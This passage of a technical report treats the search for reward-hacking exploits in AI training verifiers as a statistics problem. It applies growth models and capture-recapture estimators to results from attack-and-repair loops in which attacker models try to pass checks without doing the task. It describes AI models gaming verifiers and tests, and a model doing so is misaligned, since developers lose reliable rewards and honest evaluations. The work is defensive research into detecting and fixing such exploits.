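The models assume that a falling discovery rate means exploits are running out, but the rate can also fall because of reduced effort. Suppose the 19 finds came from 4,000 attempts in one week and the 7 from 1,000 attempts in the next. Fitting a model to finds per week again gives an estimate of 4 remaining exploits. However, the discovery rate per thousand attempts rose from 4.75 to 7, so a fit by attempt gives no finite estimate.

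Auditors should therefore measure t in attempts. If later attempts run much longer than earlier ones, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) are a better measure. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, says that analysts of security flaws should ideally use program execution time or, failing that, hours of work adjusted for skill. Public records of security flaws contain neither. An AI auditor can easily log attempts and tokens, so growth models have a better chance of working here than they have had with security flaws.

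Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that the choice of unit matters. *Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studied 218 testing jobs that companies gave to online workers. A growth model predicted the number of bugs much worse when the workers' reports were grouped by time than when they were grouped by number. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people fixing security flaws in Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a decline in fixes could partly reflect fewer people working on them.

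Attempts must also be drawn from the same set of tasks throughout the search. If an auditor works through 200 tasks in order, the second half of the search covers different tasks from the first. The rate of discovery may then fall only because the later tasks have better verifiers, or hold steady even though the auditor has found nearly all the exploits in each task. Spreading the attempts over all the tasks in random order avoids this.

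Another problem is that searchers learn as they go. An auditor who discovers one kind of exploit may quickly find ten more like it, so discoveries arrive in clusters. A quiet period can therefore be misleading. In 19 of the 218 jobs that Wang and colleagues studied, the curve stayed flat for at least 20 reports and then rose substantially again. In another 86 it rose slightly after a plateau, and in the remaining 113 it stayed flat. Even those 113 jobs may have had many undiscovered bugs, because the researchers could compare the curves only with the bugs that workers eventually found.

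If the developer replaces the auditor with a stronger model, the old curve no longer applies, because the new auditor has its own a and b. Rajan's stronger attacker, for example, found more than twice as many hackable tasks as the weaker one. An analyst who adds the new auditor's finds to the old curve will mistake the auditor's greater skill for an environment with more exploits.

### The record in software and security

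Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, observed that different growth models can give very different predictions of a program's future reliability. They developed ways for users to choose the most appropriate model for their own data, rather than trying to find the best model in general. A common way to test a model is to predict one find ahead. The analyst fits the model to the first ten finds, predicts the wait for the eleventh, then adds the eleventh and predicts the twelfth. By the end of the log, the analyst can see whether the predictions were consistently too long or too short. In related comparisons on real failure data, the Jelinski-Moranda model fitted by maximum likelihood gave some extremely poor predictions, while some other models did quite well.

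This test is sensible, but it measures only short-range prediction. Two curves can give almost the same near-term forecast and very different totals, as the row with 15 finds in the table shows. A model that passes may therefore still be useless for estimating how many exploits remain.

Growth models have had some success in ordinary software testing. Engineers compared nine of these models on several releases of a product and found that the simple exponential model gave the most stable and accurate predictions. However, they had to modify the data or the fitting technique for different releases, so it is hard to know how well the model would have done otherwise. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) summarizes earlier research in which curve fitting was less accurate than capture-recapture for document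 inspections, where reviewers look for defects by reading.

Security flaws are probably a closer comparison for exploits, because people usually find them by looking for them. To test whether the supply of such flaws runs out, Rescorla fitted both a straight line and an exponential curve to the discovery rates for four operating systems with between 39 and 111 reported flaws each (*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, 2004). None of the fits showed a significant decline. For Windows NT 4.0, the exponential fit failed. For Solaris 2.5.1, the estimated time constant of the decline was 48.5 quarters with a standard error of 34.8, so the data were compatible with almost any rate of depletion or none. Rescorla notes that a constant discovery rate would imply an effectively infinite number of flaws.

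An exponential fit to the pooled ages of 1,391 flaws from many programs implied a total of only 1,521 flaws. But Rescorla warns that this sample exaggerates the decline in discoveries, because many of the programs were only a few years old and could not yet have produced reports of old flaws.

Ozment argued that Rescorla's database often gave the wrong date for a flaw's first appearance, and traced the flaws in one operating system, OpenBSD 2.2, through its source code. When Ozment counted related flaws separately, for a total of 79, none of seven growth models passed the tests of fit and prediction, but three passed when related flaws were counted as one, for a total of 68. All three gave a current discovery rate of 0.030 or 0.031 flaws a day, but they disagreed on the share of flaws already found. One model estimated 58% and another 51%, and for the third the measure was undefined. A separate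 test could not rule out a constant discovery rate.

The strongest evidence that flaws do run out comes from *Milk or Wine* (2006), a longer study of the same system. Ozment and Schechter tracked seven and a half years of reports of flaws that were already present in OpenBSD 2.3. The reports covered 58 flaws in the first half of that period and 28 in the second. The decline became statistically significant only after about six years.

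Applying the two-halves formula to these counts gives a total of about 112 flaws, with 26 left to find. The 95% interval for the number left runs from fewer than 10 to more than 100. Ozment and Schechter instead tried seven growth models, and only the logarithmic one passed their tests. They report that the flaws found made up 67.6% of the total, which would leave about 40. That percentage is difficult to interpret, because a logarithmic curve has no finite total. The fitted discovery rate, which fell from 0.051 to 0.024 flaws a day, is easier to defend.

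Even the fall in the rate could mean either that fewer flaws remained or that people were searching less, because Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching or how hard. Ozment thought that effort had probably increased between 1997 and 2002, as interest in computer security grew. If so, the flaws were running out faster than the reports suggest, but if interest in this particular system later faded, they were running out more slowly.

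Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020, adding 114 flaws that came to light after the earlier study ended. Some were in newer code, so the count does not directly test the estimate of 26. The density of known flaws fell in almost every release, which supports depletion, though recent releases may look better partly because people have had less time to find their flaws. A tenth of all the flaws had been in released code for more than 7.3 years before they were patched.

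The OpenBSD data also include a long false plateau. People found few flaws between November 2011 and May 2013, and an analyst fitting a growth model at the end of that period could easily have concluded that almost none remained. Version 5.6, released later, had 9 flaws in new code and 6 more in code inherited from earlier versions.

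## Discovery curves when exploits are repaired as they are found

Growth models assume that the environment either stays the same during the search or changes in one simple way. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) notes that in the Jelinski-Moranda model, each fix lowers the number of remaining errors by exactly one. But a repair to a verifier may block several exploits, expose an exploit that the attacker had no reason to look for before, or add a new flaw.

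### How a repair changes the search

Repairing one exploit can raise the discovery rate of another, because an attacker who wants only the reward has little reason to try a second exploit while the first still works. Suppose a task has two exploits. The attacker always tries the easier one first, and it works 90% of the time. When it fails, the attacker tries the harder one, which works half the time. The harder exploit therefore succeeds in 5% of attempts at the task. Once the developer blocks the easier one, that rate rises tenfold to 50%, whereas the basic growth models assume that each exploit's discovery rate stays constant. Similarly, in ordinary software, testers sometimes cannot reach one fault until they have corrected another.

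Zeng and colleagues describe a sequence like this on one KernelBench task. One model found five different exploits in turn, and a second model repaired the verifier after each one. After the fifth repair, three more attempts failed, but a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, later found another exploit.

The same thing happens across whole benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor called BenchJack to attack ten benchmarks for AI agents, and had a coding model repair the flaws BenchJack found. The original exploits almost stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. Those four were better designed to begin with, with features such as stronger isolation between the agent and the verifier. Three rounds of repair brought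 the share of hackable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them.

Repairs can also block exploits that nobody has found on a given task. Because KernelBench tasks share a verifier, Zhong and colleagues let models working on different tasks share their repairs. The final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. An analyst who looked only at discoveries on that task would have had no record of the repairs that were removing its exploits.

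Some repairs make a verifier weaker. In one version of the Terminal-Bench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the attacking model could not read the verifier's code. The resulting repairs cut the success rate of a stronger model's own attacks from 35.7% to 17.1%, but raised its success rate with eight publicly documented exploits from 42.9% to 50.7%. They suggest that the repairs added code that the documented exploits could use.

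To tell original exploits from those introduced by repairs, an auditor can save a copy of the verifier before each repair and try every later exploit on the saved copies. If an exploit works on the original verifier, it was present from the start. If it works only after a particular repair, that repair probably introduced it. An exploit could fail on an older copy for a trivial reason, so the auditor may have to adapt it a little.

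### Growth models with imperfect repair

Software engineers use the term *imperfect debugging* for repairs that fail to remove a fault or that add another. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) extends the Jelinski-Moranda model with a probability p that a repair removes the fault and a probability r that it introduces a new one. Leaving out a further factor for changing requirements, the discovery rate after i finds is

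(N − (p − r)i)φ.

Each find now lowers the number of exploits by p − r on average, instead of by 1. Setting p = 1 and r = 0 gives the original model. If a verifier starts with 30 exploits, p is 0.9 and r is 0.2, the auditor will need about 43 finds (30/0.7) to remove them all. If r is as large as p, the number of exploits will not fall on average. When repairs tend to block several exploits at once, the analyst can replace p with the average number blocked, which may be greater than 1.

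The Goel-Okumoto model has similar extensions. One of those listed in *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020), a model by Yamada, adds a parameter α. The total number of faults starts at a and grows by αa per unit of effort, so the discovery curve rises at the rate

dm/dt = b(a(1 + αt) − m),

which gives

m(t) = a(1 − α/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) + αat.

The first term levels off, as in the basic model. The second keeps growing, so the curve eventually becomes a straight line whose slope is the rate at which repairs add flaws.

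It is hard to estimate α from a discovery curve. In the earlier hypothetical audit, with 19 finds and then 7, the basic model and a model with imperfect repair and an α of 10% per thousand attempts both fit the counts exactly. Both also imply that about 4 exploits remain, but their forecasts are very different. The model with imperfect repair predicts 6.5 finds in the next 2,000 attempts, compared with 3.5 for the basic model, and 46 by the time the search reaches ten times its original length, provided that the developer keeps repairing the verifier at the same pace and no more carefully.

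An auditor with saved copies of the verifier can estimate α directly instead of inferring it from the curve. If 3 of 40 exploits work only on versions after a particular repair, that gives a rough estimate of how often repairs introduce exploits that the search can find.

Imperfect repair is also a reason to consider models that assume no finite total of exploits. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes infinitely many faults because a repair can introduce new faults or remove old ones incompletely. Similarly, the number of exploits that auditors find across all versions of a verifier may keep growing, even if each version has only a modest number.

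### The attack-and-repair loop

Zhong and colleagues automated verifier repair with a loop of three models. The *hacker* tries to earn the reward without doing the task. The *fixer* changes the verifier to block the exploit the hacker used. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the verifier accepts the solver's work. In the next round, the hacker attacks the changed verifier.

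The hacker can read the verifier's code, which a policy in training normally can't. This advantage is meant to help a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might find without it. The hacker has up to three attempts per round, and the loop ends if it fails repeatedly.

Zeng and colleagues added more checks. A reviewing model must approve each repair, and the repaired verifier must accept every honest solution already on file. A solver that has seen neither the verifier's code nor the reference solution must then complete the task. If a repair fails any check, the fixer receives the reasons and tries again.

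They ran this version on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, after moving each verifier into a separate container. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, worked on each task for up to 15 rounds, for an average of about $1.45 per task. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the verifiers as they stood after different numbers of rounds, making three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows its *attack success rate* (the share of its deliberate attempts to cheat that succeeded) and the share of its honest attempts that the verifier accepted.

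| Rounds of repair | Attacks without hints | Attacks with sight of the verifier | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| 0 (verifier moved) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Without hints, nearly all of the improvement came in the first five rounds. All five rates after the move lie within roughly half a percentage point of a curve that decays towards a floor of about 12%, with each round removing about 40% of the excess. But the evidence for a floor is weak. The fall from 13.1% to 12.1% is a difference of 3 successes in 306 attempts, so the true rate could easily have been declining slowly or rising slightly.

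When the attacker could see the verifier, its success rate was still falling after 15 rounds. A logarithmic curve with no floor fits each rate to within about 2.5 percentage points and predicts a success rate of 58% after 30 rounds. A straight line through the last three rates predicts 48%. Both forecasts apply only to this attacker and this repair loop.

Neither column is a discovery curve, because an attack success rate doesn't count distinct exploits. The loop's log does contain a series of finds, but plotting them against rounds isn't useful. On a single task, each round can produce at most one find, and the loop ends when the hacker stops finding any, so the curve would be close to a straight line that stops abruptly, whether the task began with 6 exploits or 60. The growth models need the number of attempts between finds. With only three attempts per round, the log will often record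 this number as 1, 2, 3 or "more than 3", which gives little information about how quickly the discovery rate is falling.

To get a usable curve, a developer could leave the verifier unchanged during a longer search, fit a model to the finds, and then repair it. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar search, but to improve the repairs rather than to fit a model. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unchanged environment, in at most 45 attempts, and then made a single repair. After that repair, Opus 5's success rate when it could see the verifier was 83.3%, or 72.5% when they omitted the checks on honest work. The loop lowered the rate to 63.1%.

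This is some evidence that repeated attacks on an unchanged verifier miss exploits that repairs would expose. But the single repair cost about $0.24 per task, a sixth of the loop's cost, so some of the loop's advantage may come from its larger budget. A developer can combine the two methods by alternating long searches with repairs and fitting a separate model to each search.

### Why a flat success rate is not a count

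After 15 rounds, Opus 5 could hack 18 of the 102 tasks in three attempts without hints, and 73 of them when it could read the verifier. At least 55 tasks therefore still had an exploit that the attacks without hints had missed. The 37 successful attempts without hints, 12% of the total, all came from those 18 tasks, on which about two thirds of the attempts succeeded. An overall success rate of 12% can thus reflect a small group of very weak verifiers alongside many others whose exploits are harder to find.

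The gap was even wider on 53 KernelBench tasks that Zeng and colleagues put through the loop. Opus 5's success rate fell to zero both without hints and with descriptions of known exploits, but it was still 81.1% when the model could see the verifier. An auditor who tested only the first two conditions would have concluded that the exploits were gone.

Known exploits become a poor test once the environment has changed. After the verifier was moved in the Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5 succeeded less often with descriptions of eight known exploits (18.3%) than without them (30.1%). The descriptions may have directed it towards attacks that no longer worked.

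Another problem is that a verifier can become more vulnerable to known attacks between rounds of repair, as happened in the earlier KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 15 publicly reported exploits, collected 133 attacks, and tested these same attacks on the verifier after different rounds. The success rate was 62% before any repairs, 17% after round 2, 41% after round 5, and 0% from round 8 onwards.

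The rise to 41% came from a later change to the saved verifiers, not from a repair that reopened old exploits. The loop had made the verifier so strict that it rejected honest solutions, so the team relaxed two of its checks. Before this change, the round-5 verifier accepted only 5% of the attacks but also rejected every honest solution, so much of its apparent security came from checks that no developer could have kept. Fitting a growth model through 62, 17, 41 and 0 would therefore mix the effect of the repairs with the effect of relaxing the checks.

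The loop continued for 14 rounds, counting those that only imported repairs from other tasks, and its hacker was still finding new exploits at the end, so the zeros don't mean that exploits had run out. Yet none of the 133 attacks had succeeded since round 8, nor had any of the 49 attacks that each of two stronger models made without hints.

Zhong and colleagues argue that it was fair to reuse old attacks, because the attackers saw neither the verifier nor their results and so would have submitted the same work each time. This is reasonable for those attackers, but a policy in training learns from its results, so zero successes from a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence about training than about a single evaluation.

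Liu, Mou and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated systems of regulations (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, 2026). They trained a model to score well under a set of rules and added a new rule to close each loophole it exploited. In most of the five systems they ran for 100 rounds, the best score levelled off early, while the number of loopholes found kept growing. Many of the added rules addressed the wording of a strategy rather than how it worked, and the model sometimes adapted an old strategy to the new rules' wording. The count therefore includes some repeats, which an auditor using the repair rule would merge if one broader repair blocked them all.

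At least one published report describes a similar loop before a large training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes a dedicated agent that searched the training environments for exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen in earlier training, and searches after each repair kept exposing more. The searches continued until the agent could find no exploit in any environment.

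During the training run, the share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2%. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been almost 500 confirmed hacks per step. The developers also withdrew the reward from confirmed hacks, which would have discouraged the policy from repeating them, so the low rate can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

### Repairs that reject honest work

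An attack success rate can fall because the verifier has become too strict. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the verifier originally accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions, but after round 8 it accepted none. The loop had checked each repair against a single reference solution, which didn't use a standard method that many honest solutions rely on, so the reference solution still passed when a repair blocked that method.

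The fixer corrected the problem in round 11, which raised acceptance of Gemini's honest solutions to 94%. Later rounds imported the faulty repair again from other tasks, and acceptance fell back to zero. Even the corrected version accepted only 22% of the honest solutions by Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write its programs differently. In training, if other attempts in the same group succeeded, honest solutions rejected in this way would receive a negative advantage, and the policy would learn to avoid a valid way of doing the task.

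With a model as the solver, repairs cause fewer rejections of honest attempts, but they still cause some. Zhong and colleagues used such a solver throughout on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the acceptance rate for honest attempts still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On one task, the repaired verifier compared submissions so closely with a reference that it rejected reasonable variations.

The extra checks used by Zeng and colleagues did better on their own set of tasks, where acceptance fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%. Removing all three checks reduced it to 71.2%. Removing any one of them left it at 87% or higher, so the checks seem to overlap considerably. After one repair, all 11 stored honest solutions passed, but a new solver's equally valid solution failed because the verifier no longer received a file it needed. The fixer then corrected the repair.

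The losses were larger on 155 tasks from SETA. Acceptance of honest attempts fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Whether stricter repairs are worthwhile depends partly on how often the policy tries to cheat. Suppose it tries in 10% of episodes on the Terminal-Bench tasks and succeeds at the same rates as Opus 5 without hints. About 7.7% of the rewards would go to hacks in the original environments, and about 1.5% after 15 rounds of repairs with all the checks. Without the checks, attacks without hints succeed 7.5% of the time rather than 12.1%, and about 1.2% of the rewards would go to hacks. Dropping the checks would thus reduce the share going to hacks by a further 0.3 percentage points, but the developer would lose more than a fifth of the honest rewards.

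Some repairs reject few or no honest solutions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes, such as removing access to files that the task did not require, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering task success. Its models were not told to cheat, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the changes would withstand a determined search for exploits. A developer can try restrictions like these first, then run the loop and measure how many honest solutions each later repair rejects.

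## Estimating the total from the overlap between audits

If two auditors search the same environment separately, an analyst can estimate the total number of exploits without knowing how quickly either auditor found them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way. They catch a batch of animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

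### Two auditors

Suppose an environment has N exploits. Auditor A finds each one with probability p₁ and auditor B with probability p₂, and neither's success affects the other's. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, give the chances for a pair of inspectors like this: both find a given defect with probability p₁p₂, and both miss it with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). On average A finds Np₁ exploits, B finds Np₂, and Np₁p₂ are on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves N. Replacing the averages with the observed counts n₁, n₂ and m gives the *Lincoln-Petersen estimator*,

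N = n₁n₂ / m.

Subtracting the distinct exploits on the two lists leaves

exploits missed = (found only by A) × (found only by B) / (found by both).

For example, suppose A finds 24 exploits, B finds 18, and 9 are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 18/9 = 48. The auditors have 33 distinct exploits between them, so about 15 remain. The overlap also gives each auditor's sensitivity. A found 9 of B's 18, or 50%, and B found 9 of A's 24, or 37.5%.

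Chance errors in m do not cancel out. An overlap of 6 would raise the estimate from 48 to 72, while an overlap of 12 would lower it only to 36. The formula therefore tends to overestimate when samples are small, a bias that Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, also mention. Chapman's correction removes most of it:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

In the example, this gives an estimated total of 25 × 19/10 − 1 = 46.5 exploits, of which both audits missed 13.5. Chapman's formula also gives a finite estimate when the lists do not overlap, but that estimate is usually much too low.

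The usual variance for Chapman's estimate is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)),

which is about 58 here, for a standard error of 7.6. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 46.5 gives a range of 31.5 to 61.5. The lower end is impossible, because the auditors have already found 33. A better method divides and multiplies the 13.5 missed exploits by the factor

exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance/13.5²)),

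which is about 2.8. The 95% interval for the number missed then runs from about 5 to 38, and the interval for the total from 38 to 71.

Berenberg and Bagrow use a newer formula by Webster and Kemp, which gives about 18 missed exploits in this example. The choice among the three formulas matters much less than the width of the interval.

A developer can predict that width before paying for the audits. The standard error, as a share of N, is roughly √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(Np₁p₂)). With 50 exploits and two auditors who each find half of them, it is 14%. If each auditor finds only a fifth, it is 57%, the expected overlap is only 2 exploits, and about one pair of audits in eight would have no overlap.

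### What the formula assumes

The set of exploits must be the same for both auditors. If the developer repairs A's 24 exploits before B starts, B cannot find any of them, and the overlap is zero whatever the true total. Both auditors should search the same tasks in the same saved copy of the environment. If A searches tasks 1 to 150 and B searches tasks 51 to 200, only the exploits found in tasks 51 to 150 can be compared.

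The auditors must also work independently. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) note in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common, and that inspectors who specialize in different types of defects find fewer in common. Collaboration therefore lowers the estimate and specialization raises it. Keeping the auditors apart prevents collaboration, but two AI models can still have similar blind spots.

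The estimate allows the two auditors to differ in skill, but it assumes that each auditor is equally likely to find any exploit. This is rarely true, and the error can be large. In the earlier hypothetical environment with 17 easy exploits and 100 hard ones, suppose each auditor has an 84% chance of finding each easy exploit and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each auditor finds about 19 exploits, and about 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is then about 30, but the true total is 117. Both auditors tend to find the same easy exploits, so their large overlap makes the search look nearly complete.

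The two-halves formula for growth models gave the same estimate of 30 for this environment because the two formulas are algebraically identical when both auditors find equal numbers of exploits. Similar totals from a discovery curve and an overlap don't confirm the estimate, since differences in how hard exploits are to find push both totals down.

Finally, the analyst must recognize when both auditors have found the same exploit. Berenberg and Bagrow had a similar problem when they used overlapping datasets to estimate how many causes and effects people recognize. Different datasets described the same cause in different words, so they merged two descriptions if a program scored their similarity above 0.95. They estimated a total of about 293,000 causes and effects, less than 6% of which appeared in the datasets. Because the datasets covered so little of the total, a few missed or mistaken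 merges could change the estimate a great deal. For exploits, the repair rule described earlier is more reliable than comparing descriptions.

Gadrich and Katriel show that an analyst can estimate the number of defects without matching the inspectors' finds, provided there are many separate items to inspect. The analyst counts how many defects each inspector found in each item, then divides the product of the two inspectors' average counts by the covariance of the counts, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. The result estimates the average number of defects per item. If the 48 exploits in the example above were scattered over 200 tasks, the standard error for the total would be about 14, compared with about 11 if the auditors could match their finds.

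But this method requires the exploits to be scattered at random. If some tasks have much weaker verifiers than others, both auditors will find more exploits on those tasks, so the covariance will rise and the estimate will be too low.

### More than two auditors

With several auditors, the analyst can relax the assumption that all exploits are equally easy to find. The data are a table with one row per exploit and one column per auditor, showing who found what. Briand and colleagues compare four models from biology for such a table:

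- **M0:** every auditor has the same chance of finding every exploit.
- **Mt:** auditors differ in skill, but every exploit is equally easy to find. The *t* stands for time, because biologists catch more animals on some days than on others. Lincoln-Petersen is the two-auditor version.
- **Mh:** exploits differ in difficulty, but all auditors are equally skilled. The *h* stands for heterogeneity.
- **Mth:** both differ, and the chance that an auditor finds an exploit is the auditor's skill multiplied by the exploit's ease.

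Repeated runs of one AI model with one prompt fit Mh well, since every run has the same skill. Runs of different AI models are closer to Mth. But Mth assumes that an exploit that is hard for one auditor is hard for all of them, so it does not allow for specialists.

For Mt, maximum likelihood gives approximately the value of N that solves

1 − D/N = (1 − n₁/N)(1 − n₂/N) … (1 − n_k/N),

where D is the number of distinct exploits found and k is the number of auditors. The left side is the share of exploits that everyone missed. The right side multiplies together the shares that each auditor missed, which is correct if they work independently.

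The most common estimator for Mh is the *jackknife*. The analyst leaves out each auditor in turn and sees how many exploits disappear from the combined list. These are the ones that only the omitted auditor had found. If the last auditor added many exploits, another auditor would probably add more. Assuming that the number still missing shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the estimated total is

N = D + f₁(k − 1)/k,

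where f₁ is the number of exploits that exactly one auditor found. Since f₁ cannot exceed D, this version never gives a total more than twice the number already found. If the auditors have found only a quarter of the exploits, the jackknife cannot reveal it. Higher-order versions also use the exploits that two or more auditors found.

Chao's estimator uses f₁ together with f₂, the number of exploits that exactly two auditors found:

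N = D + ((k − 1)/k) × f₁²/(2f₂).

When all exploits are equally easy to find, the last term equals the number missed, on average. When some are easier to find than others, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the average number missed is at least this large. Chao's formula therefore gives a lower bound on average, though chance can push a particular estimate above the true total. The factor (k − 1)/k matters when there are only a few auditors, but it is close to 1 for a long log of separate hacks, so the earlier calculations with f₁²/(2f₂) left it out.

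An estimator for Mth, also by Chao and colleagues, starts from the share of finds that are singletons. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) works through an example with six samples of bug reports. The samples contain 22 finds of 12 distinct bugs, 7 of which appear in only one sample. The formula divides 12 by 1 − 7/22, which gives 17.6. It then adds 6.4 because some bugs turn up much more often than others, for an estimate of 24 bugs in total.

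The table compares the estimators on that example and on the average counts from four auditors in the environment with 17 easy and 100 hard exploits. All the figures except the 24 are new calculations.

| | Four auditors, 117 exploits | Example with six samples, true total unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items found | 36 | 12 |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | 38 | 14 |
| Mh, jackknife | 49 | 18 |
| Mth | 57 | 24 |
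| Mh, Chao's lower bound | 71 | 22 |

In the first column, the estimators that allow for differences in difficulty do better than Mt, but all fall well short of 117. Each auditor has only a 5% chance of finding a hard exploit, so four auditors together miss 81% of them. In the second column, the estimated number of undiscovered bugs ranges from 2 to 12, and there are too few finds to tell which model is right.

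### Three runs on 49 real tasks

Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified provides enough detail to try these methods on real verifiers. The stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, searched the same 49 tasks three times with the same prompt. It found 28 hackable tasks in the first run, 29 in the second and 28 in the third. It hacked 35 tasks in at least one run and 29 in at least two.

If 35 tasks appear in at least one of the three runs and 29 appear in at least two, then 6 appear in exactly one. The runs contain 85 finds in total, so 8 tasks must appear in exactly two runs and 21 in all three (6 + 16 + 63 = 85).

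Rajan published the counts, and the estimates that follow are new calculations from them. Chao's lower bound is

35 + (2/3) × 6²/(2 × 8) = 36.5,

so the attacker probably missed at least one or two tasks that it could have hacked. The 95% interval around this figure, calculated in the same way as before, runs from about 35 to 45.

The jackknife gives 35 + 6 × 2/3 = 39. It assumes that the number of hackable tasks still missing after k runs shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Two runs find 33 on average and three find 35, so 6 must be missing after two runs and 4 after three. On the same assumption, a fourth run should find about one new task.

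Mth gives about 38, while Mt gives 35.3. Mt assumes that all the tasks are equally easy to hack, but there is some reason to doubt this. If they were, about 3 should have appeared once, 13 twice and 18 three times. The actual counts were 6, 8 and 21, with more tasks at both extremes, as one would expect if some tasks are easier to hack than others.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimator does even worse. It gives an average total of about 34 when applied to two of the three runs, which is fewer than the 35 hackable tasks the three runs found together.

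All these estimates count tasks, not exploits. This limits the possible error, because only 14 of the 49 tasks remain.

The estimates also cover only what this attacker could find with this prompt, which included part of the reference fix. If Sonnet 5.5 had almost no chance of hacking a task, that task would be missing from all three runs, and the overlap would not reveal it. A different attacker could therefore find more than 39 hackable tasks without contradicting the jackknife estimate.

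Some of the six singletons may also be artefacts of the test system. Between 7 and 21 patches in each run returned no test result, so the attacker may have hacked a task in two runs but received credit for only one. These false singletons would raise the estimates. Lost results can also hide a hackable task altogether.

The stricter rule counts a patch only if it behaves differently from the reference on an input from the bug report. Under this rule, the three runs found 12, 11 and 9 hackable tasks. Estimating the total would also require the overlap among these three sets, which should be in the per-task results behind the paper.

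### How well these estimates work in software inspections

In a software inspection, several people separately read the same document and list its defects. Capture-recapture was first used for this in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Eick and colleagues, who introduced it, applied Mt to design documents. They could not know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors mostly agreed, but this is weak evidence because their impressions were probably based on the same discovered defects as the estimates.

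Later researchers used documents with a known number of defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, and Mt underestimated the total. They then separated the mistakes that many readers had found from those that few had found, and made an estimate for each group. One way of dividing the mistakes reduced the underestimate, but another produced an overestimate. An auditor would have to choose how to divide the findings without knowing the true total.

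The evaluation by Briand and colleagues is more thorough. Six to eight professionals at NASA had inspected each of eight versions of requirements documents, which had 15 to 29 known defects each. For each version, Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimates with the known number of defects. Two people had already merged the inspectors' lists, so matching errors were probably small.

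With two inspectors, the median jackknife estimate was 52% too low, and the median Mt estimate was 45% too low. With three inspectors, they were 28% and 34% too low. Chao's estimators were closer to the truth on average but were sometimes far too high. The worst estimate by any method for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

Results were much better with four or more inspectors, with median errors for Mh between 5% and 16%. Briand and colleagues therefore recommend using the jackknife with at least four inspectors. They treated a median error above 20% as unacceptable, so a developer who needs more accuracy should use more inspectors, and one who can tolerate larger errors might manage with three. Biologists usually recommend at least five samples, and preferably seven or ten.

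Allowing for differences between inspectors as well as between defects did not clearly improve the estimates. Briand and colleagues suggest that the NASA inspectors may have been too similar in skill for the adjustment to matter. A team of weak and strong AI models might give a different result.

The jackknife was also more dependable than Chao's estimator. Chao's formula requires at least one defect that exactly two inspectors found, and it failed for about 4% of the teams with four or more inspectors, while the jackknife never failed for teams of that size. A common variant of Chao's formula replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which works even when f₂ is zero. However, the earlier *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the best model sometimes produces extreme outliers, which could discourage people from using it.

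Most of the estimates were too low, but Briand and colleagues advise against multiplying them by a correction factor from past audits. When they tried this for two inspectors, the correction removed most of the jackknife's average error but multiplied the variance of its estimates by 3.7. On individual documents, it often turned a modest underestimate into a large overestimate, or left a severe underestimate too low.

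In experiments with program code, however, Mt consistently overestimated the total, which the researchers attributed to the inspectors having already found nearly all the defects. An earlier simulation also found that the jackknife could overestimate severely, but Briand and colleagues did not see this in their inspections. For an auditor, underestimating is the more dangerous error because it can lead a developer to start training too soon.

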